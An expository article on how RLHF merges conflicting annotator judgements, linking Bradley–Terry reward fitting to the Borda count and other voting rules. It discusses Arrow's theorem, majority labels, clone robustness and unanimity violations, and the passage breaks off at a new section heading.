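# Aggregating conflicting user preferences when fine-tuning one language model for many users

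## How one model is trained on many people's judgements

A large language model is first trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it with a shorter round of training, much of which relies on human judgement. People called annotators read several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. Annotators often disagree, for example about whether an answer should be two sentences or a full explanation, or whether a refusal is prudent or useless. Training merges their judgements into a single pattern of behaviour, and any way of merging them amounts to a voting rule, even if the developer never thought of it as one.

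Most of the tools for this problem come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Researchers have begun applying them to language models in the last few years. Economics also becomes relevant when a company sells fine-tuning to several customers who must share the resulting model, because a customer may gain by exaggerating its preferences and the company may want to charge for influence over the model.

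### From comparisons to a policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out its standard form, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF is now only one part of fine-tuning. Developers first train the model on example answers, and they now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the part that human preferences govern as largely style, along with subtle likings that are hard to quantify. People can differ on these without anyone being wrong.

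A language model's policy gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so running the model twice on the same prompt can produce two different answers. The developer first samples several answers to each prompt and shows them to an annotator, who picks the better of two or ranks a larger set. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time; a single ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Some developers now have another language model compare the answers, guided by written principles. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that somebody still has to combine different people's views of what those principles should be.

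Next the developer fits a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each answer a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Fitting means finding the scores under which the comparisons that the annotators actually made are most probable. In practice the developer minimises the negative log-likelihood

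$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen answer in each comparison and $y^-$ the rejected one. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing; Ouyang and colleagues pinned the scale down by giving human-written demonstrations an average score of zero. The function $r$ is usually itself a language model with a new final layer that outputs a number in place of a word, which is how it can score answers no annotator ever saw. Most preference tuning, according to Lambert, still relies on Bradley–Terry models.

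Then comes the change to the language model itself. The developer looks for a policy whose answers score well on average but which stays near the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as $\pi$ shifts probability towards answers that were rare under $\pi_0$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. (Many papers write $\beta$ for this weight, or for its inverse.) *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate for answers resembling those it was fitted on,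 and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters because a policy far from $\pi_0$ can produce answers that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $r = \lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \lambda \log Z$ into the objective. For each prompt it becomes $\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential in its score.

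Because of that exponential, a small $\lambda$ exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer the first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to only these two answers gives them scores that differ by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. The tuned policy then gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$, matching the annotators' split, but 98 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues warn that this effect can turn aggregation errors that look small in the reward model into large errors in the policy.

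Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because $Z(x)$ cancels when one rewrites the reward in terms of the policy and substitutes it into the Bradley–Terry formula. They named the method direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the whole sequence, including the closed form, as the standard account.

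### Noise and conflict

The Bradley–Terry formula contains one function $r$ and no label for the person who made the choice, so chance is its only explanation when an annotator picks the lower-scoring answer. As Halpern and colleagues put it, standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a common truth.

Disagreement is sometimes just noise. People misread, get tired, or hover between two nearly equal answers, and the same person may choose differently next week. The same formula can describe such a person, with private utilities $u$ in place of shared scores. The chance of picking $y$ over $y'$ is then $\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $\beta$ is that person's choice sharpness. A person with a large $\beta$ almost always picks the answer with higher utility, while one with $\beta$ near zero picks nearly at random.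 With enough comparisons, this kind of noise averages out and the average settles on what people really want.

When many people's comparisons are pooled, a weak preference shared by everyone can look the same as a conflict between groups. For example, a hundred people might compare a short answer with a long one. In one population, everybody slightly prefers the short answer and picks it 60 per cent of the time. In another, sixty people always pick the short answer and forty always pick the long one. Both populations produce the same 60–40 data and therefore the same reward difference of 0.41. But a model that switches to short answers slightly benefits everyone in the first population, while in the second it gives forty people the answer they always reject. Collecting more comparisons only measures the 60 per cent more precisely. Showing the same person the same pair twice would distinguish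 the two cases, provided the data recorded who made each choice.

Pooled training keeps no record of where annotators disagree, and the data often could not supply one. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor to save money. When several annotators labelled the same comparison, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time, and the disagreement could have come from careless labelling or from real differences in preference. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning the model to the average preference may be undesirable where annotators disagree.

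In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which kind of disagreement occurs in practice. They used the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers had set aside cases where no annotator had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace. Layout, technical depth and ambiguous requests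 accounted for many more disagreements. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. These shares are rough, since three of the researchers sorted the examples themselves and agreed only moderately. Still, over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request, which suggests that most were not caused by carelessness.

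The same researchers then trained reward models on these data, starting from a language model with eight billion parameters. The reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators had disagreed as when they had all agreed. This happened even when the training data included every individual vote and not just the majority's. Under the formula alone, an evenly split pair should instead get nearly equal scores, given unlimited data and a free choice of scores. But a real reward model sees each pair only once or a few times and extrapolates from features of the text, so it apparently turns a contested preference into a general rule. A policy tuned on such scores takes one side of a dispute as firmly as it would follow a consensus. Developers also commonly hide disagreement from the model by reducing several votes to the majority's choice before training, and the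 public release of HelpSteer2 had dropped the examples with high disagreement.

Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooling comparisons estimates a score that depends on which answers the developer sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they minimised, so it does not recover a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem because it removes the explicit reward model without specifying whose preferences count.

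### Terms from the theory of voting

An ordinal preference is a ranking, such as $X$ above $Y$ above $Z$. A cardinal preference also includes strength, so a person might like $X$ much more than $Y$ but $Y$ only slightly more than $Z$. A pairwise comparison is the smallest piece of ordinal information. Reward scores may not measure strength of preference, even though they are numbers. In the example of the hundred people, the difference of 0.41 in the population with two firm camps came from the size of the camps, not from how much anyone cared.

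The simplest way to use rankings is the majority comparison. Take two answers, count who prefers which, and let the larger number win. An answer that beats every other answer in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. There may not be one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

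| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. These majority preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even though no individual voter's preferences do.

Three established voting methods resolve this cycle with three different winners. The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's one-vote lead over B, which leaves B ranked first. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model comes close to using the Borda count, though few developers would say they had chosen that method.

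Could a better rule avoid such trouble? Kenneth Arrow, an economist, showed in 1951 how narrow the room is. He asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one and meets four conditions:

- It works for whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- Its output is a genuine ranking, one that covers every pair and never runs in a circle.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. This is unanimity.
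- Whether A stands above B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input is hopeless, since which conditions are worth having depends on the decision at hand. Conitzer and colleagues note that most of the literature after Arrow gives up independence and allows opinions about C to influence the order of A and B. In model training, the other alternatives are whatever answers the developer happened to sample, so the choice of samples can affect which of two answers ranks higher. The theorem also concerns rankings.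 Adding up every person's utilities on a common scale would order the answers without cycles or dictators, but comparisons do not supply those utilities.

### Where training differs from an election

Each annotator sees only a tiny fraction of the endless prompts and possible answers a language model can face, whereas a voter can have an opinion on every name on a ballot. The reward model therefore has to generalise to prompts and answers that are missing from the annotators' comparisons, and from the annotators to the wider public that will use the language model. Dai and Fleisig observe that research on RLHF has concentrated almost wholly on this generalisation and has neglected how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

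*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry fitting and its broad generalisations can violate basic axioms when the reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For example, the fitted reward can violate unanimity by ranking one answer above another when every annotator prefers the second. All standard voting rules satisfy unanimity. The reward model can fail because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. If two answers differ only in a minor feature, the weight that best fits the many other comparisons can favour the wrong answer in this pair. The proof covers a simplified reward model with fixed features, though later work has extended it to richer models.

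An election also ends when the votes are counted, whereas the reward model is only an intermediate step in training. Users interact with the policy, which can be poor even when the reward model has good properties. For example, a 60–40 split can turn into an answer that appears 98 per cent of the time. But a policy can also give different answers on different occasions, a kind of variation that few electorates would accept. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same reply to a controversial question, since any one reply will leave out something that matters to one side.

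### Three departments, one model

A small example lets us compare rules by their results. A company buys one fine-tuned model for three departments with 100 users in total. For a common type of request, the model can answer in one of three styles, $X$, $Y$ or $Z$, which might differ in length, layout and technical depth. The table gives each user's utility from each style, on a scale from 0 to 1 that means the same for everyone.

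| Department | Users | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | X > Y > Z |
| D2 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Y > Z > X |
| D3 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | X > Z > Y |

This example assumes that everyone within a department has identical tastes and that utilities are comparable across departments, so that 0.5 in D1 is worth as much as 0.5 in D3. Real users satisfy neither assumption. The developer also does not see the utilities and has to work from what people choose or report.

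The rankings don't show how strongly users prefer one style to another. Users in D1 and D3 both rank $X$ first, but it is worth 0.5 more than the next best style to a user in D1 and only 0.1 more to a user in D3. Users in D2, the largest department, have the weakest preferences, with a difference of 0.3 between their best and worst styles.

Both noise and conflict also appear here. At a choice sharpness of $\beta = 10$, a user in D1 picks $Y$ over $Z$ 73 per cent of the time, and the other 27 per cent of choices are noise. The same user picks $X$ over $Y$ 99 per cent of the time, while a user in D2 picks $Y$ over $X$ 95 per cent of the time, which is conflict. In a pooled dataset, D2's choices of $Y$ over $X$ look the same as D1's noisy choices, because both appear only as comparisons that went against the scores.

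No style is best for all three departments, and reasonable rules will pick different ones.

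## What a reward model trained on pooled judgements computes

In practice, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers much as the Borda count does. The two rankings are identical in the idealised case where comparisons are unlimited and each answer can be given any score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and cannot score each answer freely, which adds further problems.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

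Take one prompt with $m$ possible answers, and write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The Borda score of an answer is its average share against the others:

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

This is the points count, rescaled. Each annotator in effect gives $y$ one point for every answer they rank below it, and $B(y)$ is the total divided by $m-1$ and by the number of annotators.

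Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),$$

where the sum runs over ordered pairs. The score $r(y)$ enters twice for each rival $z$, once where $y$ wins and once where it loses. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, so the two contributions combine into

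$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y}P(y \succ z) = (m-1)\,B(y).$$

The left side is the predicted number of contests $y$ wins under the fitted model, and the right side is the number it did win, counting each contest as the share of judgements that favoured $y$. The fitted model must match every answer's total, but its prediction for any particular pair can be wrong.

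To compare answers in the last step, let $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$, where the sum now includes every answer. For $t = r(y)$ the extra term is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, so $f(r(y)) = (m-1)B(y) + \tfrac12$ for every $y$. Since every term of $f$ rises with $t$, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Tuning the policy preserves this order in the ratio of each answer's new probability to its probability under the starting model, which is largest for the answers with the highest Borda scores.

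If the developer samples some answers more often than others, the same steps apply with a weight on each term. The Borda score then becomes the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to an answer drawn from the developer's sampling distribution.

Ernst Zermelo derived the central condition in 1929 for rating the players in a tournament, where it requires each player's expected wins under the fitted ratings to equal their actual wins. According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry model was true. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form.

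*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF. The paper is about "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were applying. For example, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both also combines the two criteria by Borda count. The paper's version of the theorem adds a small penalty on the squared scores. Without it, the loss may have no minimum at finite scores, because if everyone prefers one answer to all the rest, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The penalty adds one more increasing term to $f$, so the proof still works.

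### The three departments under pooled training

In the example of the three departments, suppose that every user compares the styles without noise. D1 and D3 prefer $X$ to $Y$ and $X$ to $Z$, so $X$ wins both contests with 55 per cent. D1 and D2 prefer $Y$ to $Z$, which gives $Y$ 85 per cent. $X$ is therefore the Condorcet winner, and 55 of the 100 users even rank it first. The Borda scores are

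$$B(X) = \tfrac{0.55+0.55}{2} = 0.55, \qquad B(Y) = \tfrac{0.45+0.85}{2} = 0.65, \qquad B(Z) = \tfrac{0.45+0.15}{2} = 0.30,$$

so pooled training puts $Y$ first. Solving the equations for the minimum gives fitted scores of about 0.28 for $Y$, 0 for $X$ and −0.71 for $Z$. The table compares the users' choices with what these scores predict.

| Contest | Users who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
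|---|---|---|
| $X$ against $Y$ | 55% | 43% |
| $X$ against $Z$ | 55% | 67% |
| $Y$ against $Z$ | 85% | 73% |

The fitted model scores $Y$ above $X$ even though users chose $X$ over $Y$ more often, and more data would not correct this. Score differences around a loop must sum to zero: $(X - Y) + (Y - Z) + (Z - X) = 0$. The differences implied by the users' choices are 0.20, 1.73 and −0.20, which sum to 1.73, so no set of scores can match all three. The fit spreads the error across the three differences so that each style's predicted number of wins matches its observed total. Because $Y$ beats $Z$ by a large margin, this raises $Y$ above $X$.

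If the starting model used the three styles equally often, the tuned policy would give $Y$ 47 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 94 per cent at $\lambda = 0.1$, even though the majorities and the average utilities both rank $X$ first, $Y$ second and $Z$ third. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores can follow a different order from the average utilities even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every contest.

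Noise in users' choices can change which option wins. At a choice sharpness of $\beta = 10$, users often choose inconsistently between $Y$ and $Z$ because most of them value the two almost equally, and $Y$'s share against $Z$ falls from 85 to 62 per cent. The Borda scores become 0.56 for $X$, 0.53 for $Y$ and 0.41 for $Z$, so pooled training picks $X$. Inconsistent choices give information about how strongly users prefer one option to another, which is missing when choices are perfectly consistent.

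### What the Borda count favours

$Y$ wins in the noiseless case because few users dislike it. Of the 100 users, 45 rank it first, 40 second and 15 last, while 55 rank $X$ first and 45 rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability, meaning that an answer scores well if it is tolerable against many alternatives, and divisive answers score poorly. Admirers call the result a compromise, while the usual complaint is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones, which some people love and others hate. A company choosing the tone of a customer-service assistant may want bland answers, but a novelist looking for a collaborator probably does not.

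The rule also limits how much any one person's strong feelings can count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score is an average of percentile ranks, where an answer's percentile for each person is the share of answers that person likes less. A person's favourite answer gets the same percentile whether it would transform their life or they only slightly prefer it. They give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information, which greatly harms the few who need it. The researchers also warn that a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could serve people whom nobody should want it to serve.

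An experiment on artificial data compared a reward model's fitted scores with the Borda count and the average utility. Each answer was a number between 0 and 1. Answers below 0.8 had a utility equal to that number, and answers above it had either twice that utility or none, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average utility therefore rises steadily to 1. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to 0.45, because answers above the threshold have no utility half the time and then lose to the answers below it. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average utility. Under mild conditions, the Borda count and the average utility rank answers in the same order if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random error to every answer, as ordinary carelessness does.

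*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) argues that there is a principled reason to choose the Borda count deliberately. Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to rank two alternatives without regard to any others, which prevents it from responding to how strongly people feel. Maskin relaxes the condition so that the ranking may also depend on how many other alternatives each person places between the two. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies both the relaxed condition and several other conditions that nearly all voting rules meet.

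The argument depends on how well the number of places between two answers in a ranking reflects the strength of a user's preference, and in the example it is a bad guide. Users in D2 rank $Z$ between $Y$ and $X$, so their preference for $Y$ over $X$ counts for two points. Users in D1 rank $X$ and $Y$ next to each other, so their preference counts for only one point, even though the difference in utility is 0.5 in D1 and 0.3 in D2.

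*Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* takes the other side of this old dispute, defending majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, the Borda count's most systematic modern advocate. The simplest objection to the Borda count is that a majority's favourite can lose. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example with five people in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Two rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets seven points and blue six, although three of the five like blue best. The maximal lottery, the alternative named in the paper's title, would always choose blue here. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

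### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When developers reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's choice, each share $P(y \succ z)$ in the proof becomes 1 or 0, and the right side of the condition counts the contests that $y$ wins. Ranking alternatives by that count is the Copeland rule, which A. H. Copeland proposed in 1951. Taking the majority's choice therefore changes the voting rule, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. In the example, $X$ wins two contests, $Y$ one and $Z$ none, so $X$ comes first.

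The size of each majority no longer matters, so 55 to 45 counts the same as 85 to 15. In the cycle of 23 voters that Conitzer and colleagues describe, each alternative wins one contest, so all three get equal scores and tuning doesn't change their relative probabilities. When the majority labels form a consistent order, as they do for the three departments, no finite scores minimise the unpenalised loss. The score gaps keep growing until a penalty or the end of training stops them, and the policy becomes very one-sided.

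A small panel's vote does not reliably match the majority of the whole population. If the developer asks three randomly chosen users to compare $X$ with $Y$, the panel votes for $X$ only 57 per cent of the time. If a new panel of three labels every comparison, $Y$ still wins, with a Borda score of 0.68 against 0.57 for $X$. In this example, each panel would need 19 members before $X$ took the lead. Datasets with three to five annotators per pair therefore give results somewhere between those of the two rules.

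Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified a condition under which standard RLHF respects majorities without any such step. According to the summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Pairwise majority consistency means that when the majority preferences form a ranking, the scores reproduce it, and Condorcet consistency means that a Condorcet winner comes first. The Copeland argument may explain why the condition works. With one vote per pair, that vote is the majority, so every recorded share is already 1 or 0.

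The condition describes much real data. InstructGPT's developers, for example, had most comparisons labelled only once. But it guarantees agreement only with the recorded votes, and one person's vote may not match the population's. A reward model that recognises styles will also be trained on $X$ against $Y$ in thousands of prompts, each labelled once by a different user. Together, those labels contain 55 votes for $X$ to every 45 for $Y$, so the model's scores for the styles move back towards the Borda order. For data with several votes per pair, Xiao and colleagues weight the loss according to which answer has the majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) states that this implements the Copeland rule, provided that the reward model can give each answer any score.

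### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score averages over the sampled answers, so the winner can depend on which answers are sampled. Let $q$ be the share of sampled answers in style $Z$. If answers in the same style tie, $Y$ does 0.05 worse than $X$ against an answer in style $X$ or $Y$, and 0.30 better against an answer in style $Z$. $Y$ therefore has the higher Borda score when $0.30\,q > 0.05\,(1-q)$, or $q > 1/7$. With one answer in each style, $q$ is $1/3$ and $Y$ wins. Adding five paraphrases of $X$ lowers $q$ to $1/8$, so $X$ wins. Adding five paraphrases of $Y$ instead also lowers $q$ to $1/8$, so $Y$ still loses to $X$. Users' preferences are the same in all three cases, and no user ranks $Z$ first.

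Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. Cloning a candidate takes a political party some effort, but a language model produces clones routinely because its samples cluster around a few ways of answering and differ mainly in wording. The number of variants of each answer therefore reflects the sampling model's tendencies. A developer can merge exact copies, but deciding which paraphrases are the same answer is harder.

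Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out what a robust method would have to do. Choose a distance $\rho$ between answers. Let $r$ be the scores learned from a set of answers, and $r'$ the scores after the developer adds a new answer $y'$ close to an existing answer $y$. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every $\delta > 0$, there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that $\rho(y,y') \le \varepsilon$ guarantees

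$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing answer } z.$$

The near-copies must get nearly the same score, and the newcomer must barely affect anyone else's. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test.

Their remedy gives each answer a weight $w(y)$. Imagine drawing a point at random from the space of all possible answers; $w(y)$ is the chance that $y$ is the sampled answer nearest to it. Ten paraphrases crowded together divide one region among them, while an unusual answer keeps a large region to itself. The developer then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers:

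$$\mathcal{L}^w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. The new scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which opponents count in proportion to the space they represent. The researchers prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if preferences change smoothly from one answer to a nearby one. They also fitted neural networks with both losses, and near-duplicates affected the standard version significantly more.

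The guarantee depends on the chosen distance. In the example, $Y$ wins if the region nearest to $Z$ covers more than one seventh of the space, and $X$ wins if it covers less. The region could easily cover more than one seventh under a distance based on length and less under one based on technical depth, or the reverse, so whoever picks the distance may also be picking the winner. That choice is at least now explicit and open to argument.

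### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

All these failures occur even when the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others. In that case, if everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ has the higher Borda score, because anyone who prefers $z$ to some third answer also prefers $y$ to that answer. Real reward models use shared parameters to score every answer, and they can fail to score $y$ above $z$ even when everyone prefers $y$.

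Ge and colleagues proved this in a linear model, where each answer $y$ has features $\phi(y)$ and the reward is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$. Each annotator ranks answers by a weighted sum of the same features, with their own weights. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry fitting, hinge loss, exponential loss and other convex losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

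An example modelled on the proof shows how the reversal happens. Three answers differ in two features, say detail and warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |

Response $a$ has one more unit of detail than $b$, and $b$ has one more unit of both detail and warmth than $c$. Two thirds of the annotators like detail and warmth equally, so they rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$. The other third dislike detail and do not care about warmth, so their ranking is the reverse. Annotators therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Since $b$ gains no more over $c$ than $a$ gains over $b$, the fitted reward gives warmth no weight, even though most annotators value it as much as detail and nobody dislikes it.

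We next add a near-copy of each answer. Each copy has 0.01 less detail, and the copy of $c$ also has 0.02 more warmth. Everyone prefers the copy of $c$ to $c$ itself, because the majority gain more from the extra warmth than they lose from the reduced detail, and the minority prefer less detail. But the weights change only slightly, to about 0.46 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so the copy of $c$ scores lower than $c$.

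Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain such reversals by a budget that limits the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large score difference in either direction. If the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, these penalties keep all the weights small. The limited weights are then fitted mainly to the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are frequent or have answers that lie far apart. Satisfying a unanimous preference between two similar answers reduces the loss only slightly, so the fitted model may reverse that preference. They show that a fixed budget can cause this even with a single annotator and no disagreement.

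Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a more flexible reward model does not guarantee unanimity either. It can still get a unanimous preference wrong when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their counterexamples grow with the model. A polynomial of degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ answers, arranged so that the fit has no freedom left for the unanimous pair, which again consists of two nearly identical answers. The theorems establish that no fixed size is safe for every dataset, but not how often a large reward model gets a unanimous preference wrong, or whether the mistake would be big enough for users to notice.

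Unanimous preferences are rare among hundreds of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a few written principles replace the voters, as in methods where a model judges answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer can easily beat another on all three, and a fitted reward could still rank the better answer lower.

The linear model also holds the features fixed, which matches a reward model that trains only a final layer on top of a frozen language model. In many systems, training changes the features too. To study how the choice of features affects the fit, Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. The first measures the information lost when the features cannot tell two answers apart. The second measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single scale of scores, like the loop in the example that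 added up to 1.73. Richer features shrink the first term but tend to enlarge the second, because they expose more disagreements that no single scale can represent. On preference data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for features of intermediate size. Training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to reach that minimum.

One way to make a reward model respect unanimous preferences is to change its training data. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between answers nobody has compared, if the differences in features between compared answers cover all directions evenly and have the same length. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference. Even coverage is harder to achieve and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Even coverage without equal lengths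 does not guarantee that the reward respects unanimous preferences, and a dataset that meets both conditions still does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency.

Another option is to replace the loss. Ge and colleagues first tried penalising disagreement with majorities instead of with individuals. This secures pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking, but it still fails unanimity, as does every linear rule that depends only on which side has the majority. Such a rule treats a 51 per cent majority the same as a unanimous one, so when the linear form forces it to overrule some majority, it may overrule a unanimous one. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top. At each place it selects the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing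 a unanimous preference. It satisfies both conditions and requires solving only a modest number of small linear programs. But it relies on every annotator's ranking being linear in the features, which guarantees that an acceptable ranking exists.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each answer's weighted sum and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions. This always works for the answers in the dataset, but not for new answers, which have no computed correction. They therefore also designed a method that makes the linear part alone break as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. On a real dataset that recorded each annotator's labels, this method broke 16 per cent fewer than Bradley–Terry fitting did. The gain is modest partly because the score is linear. Once the answers outnumber the features by more than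 one, most rankings are impossible under any choice of weights.

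## Choosing answers by majority comparison

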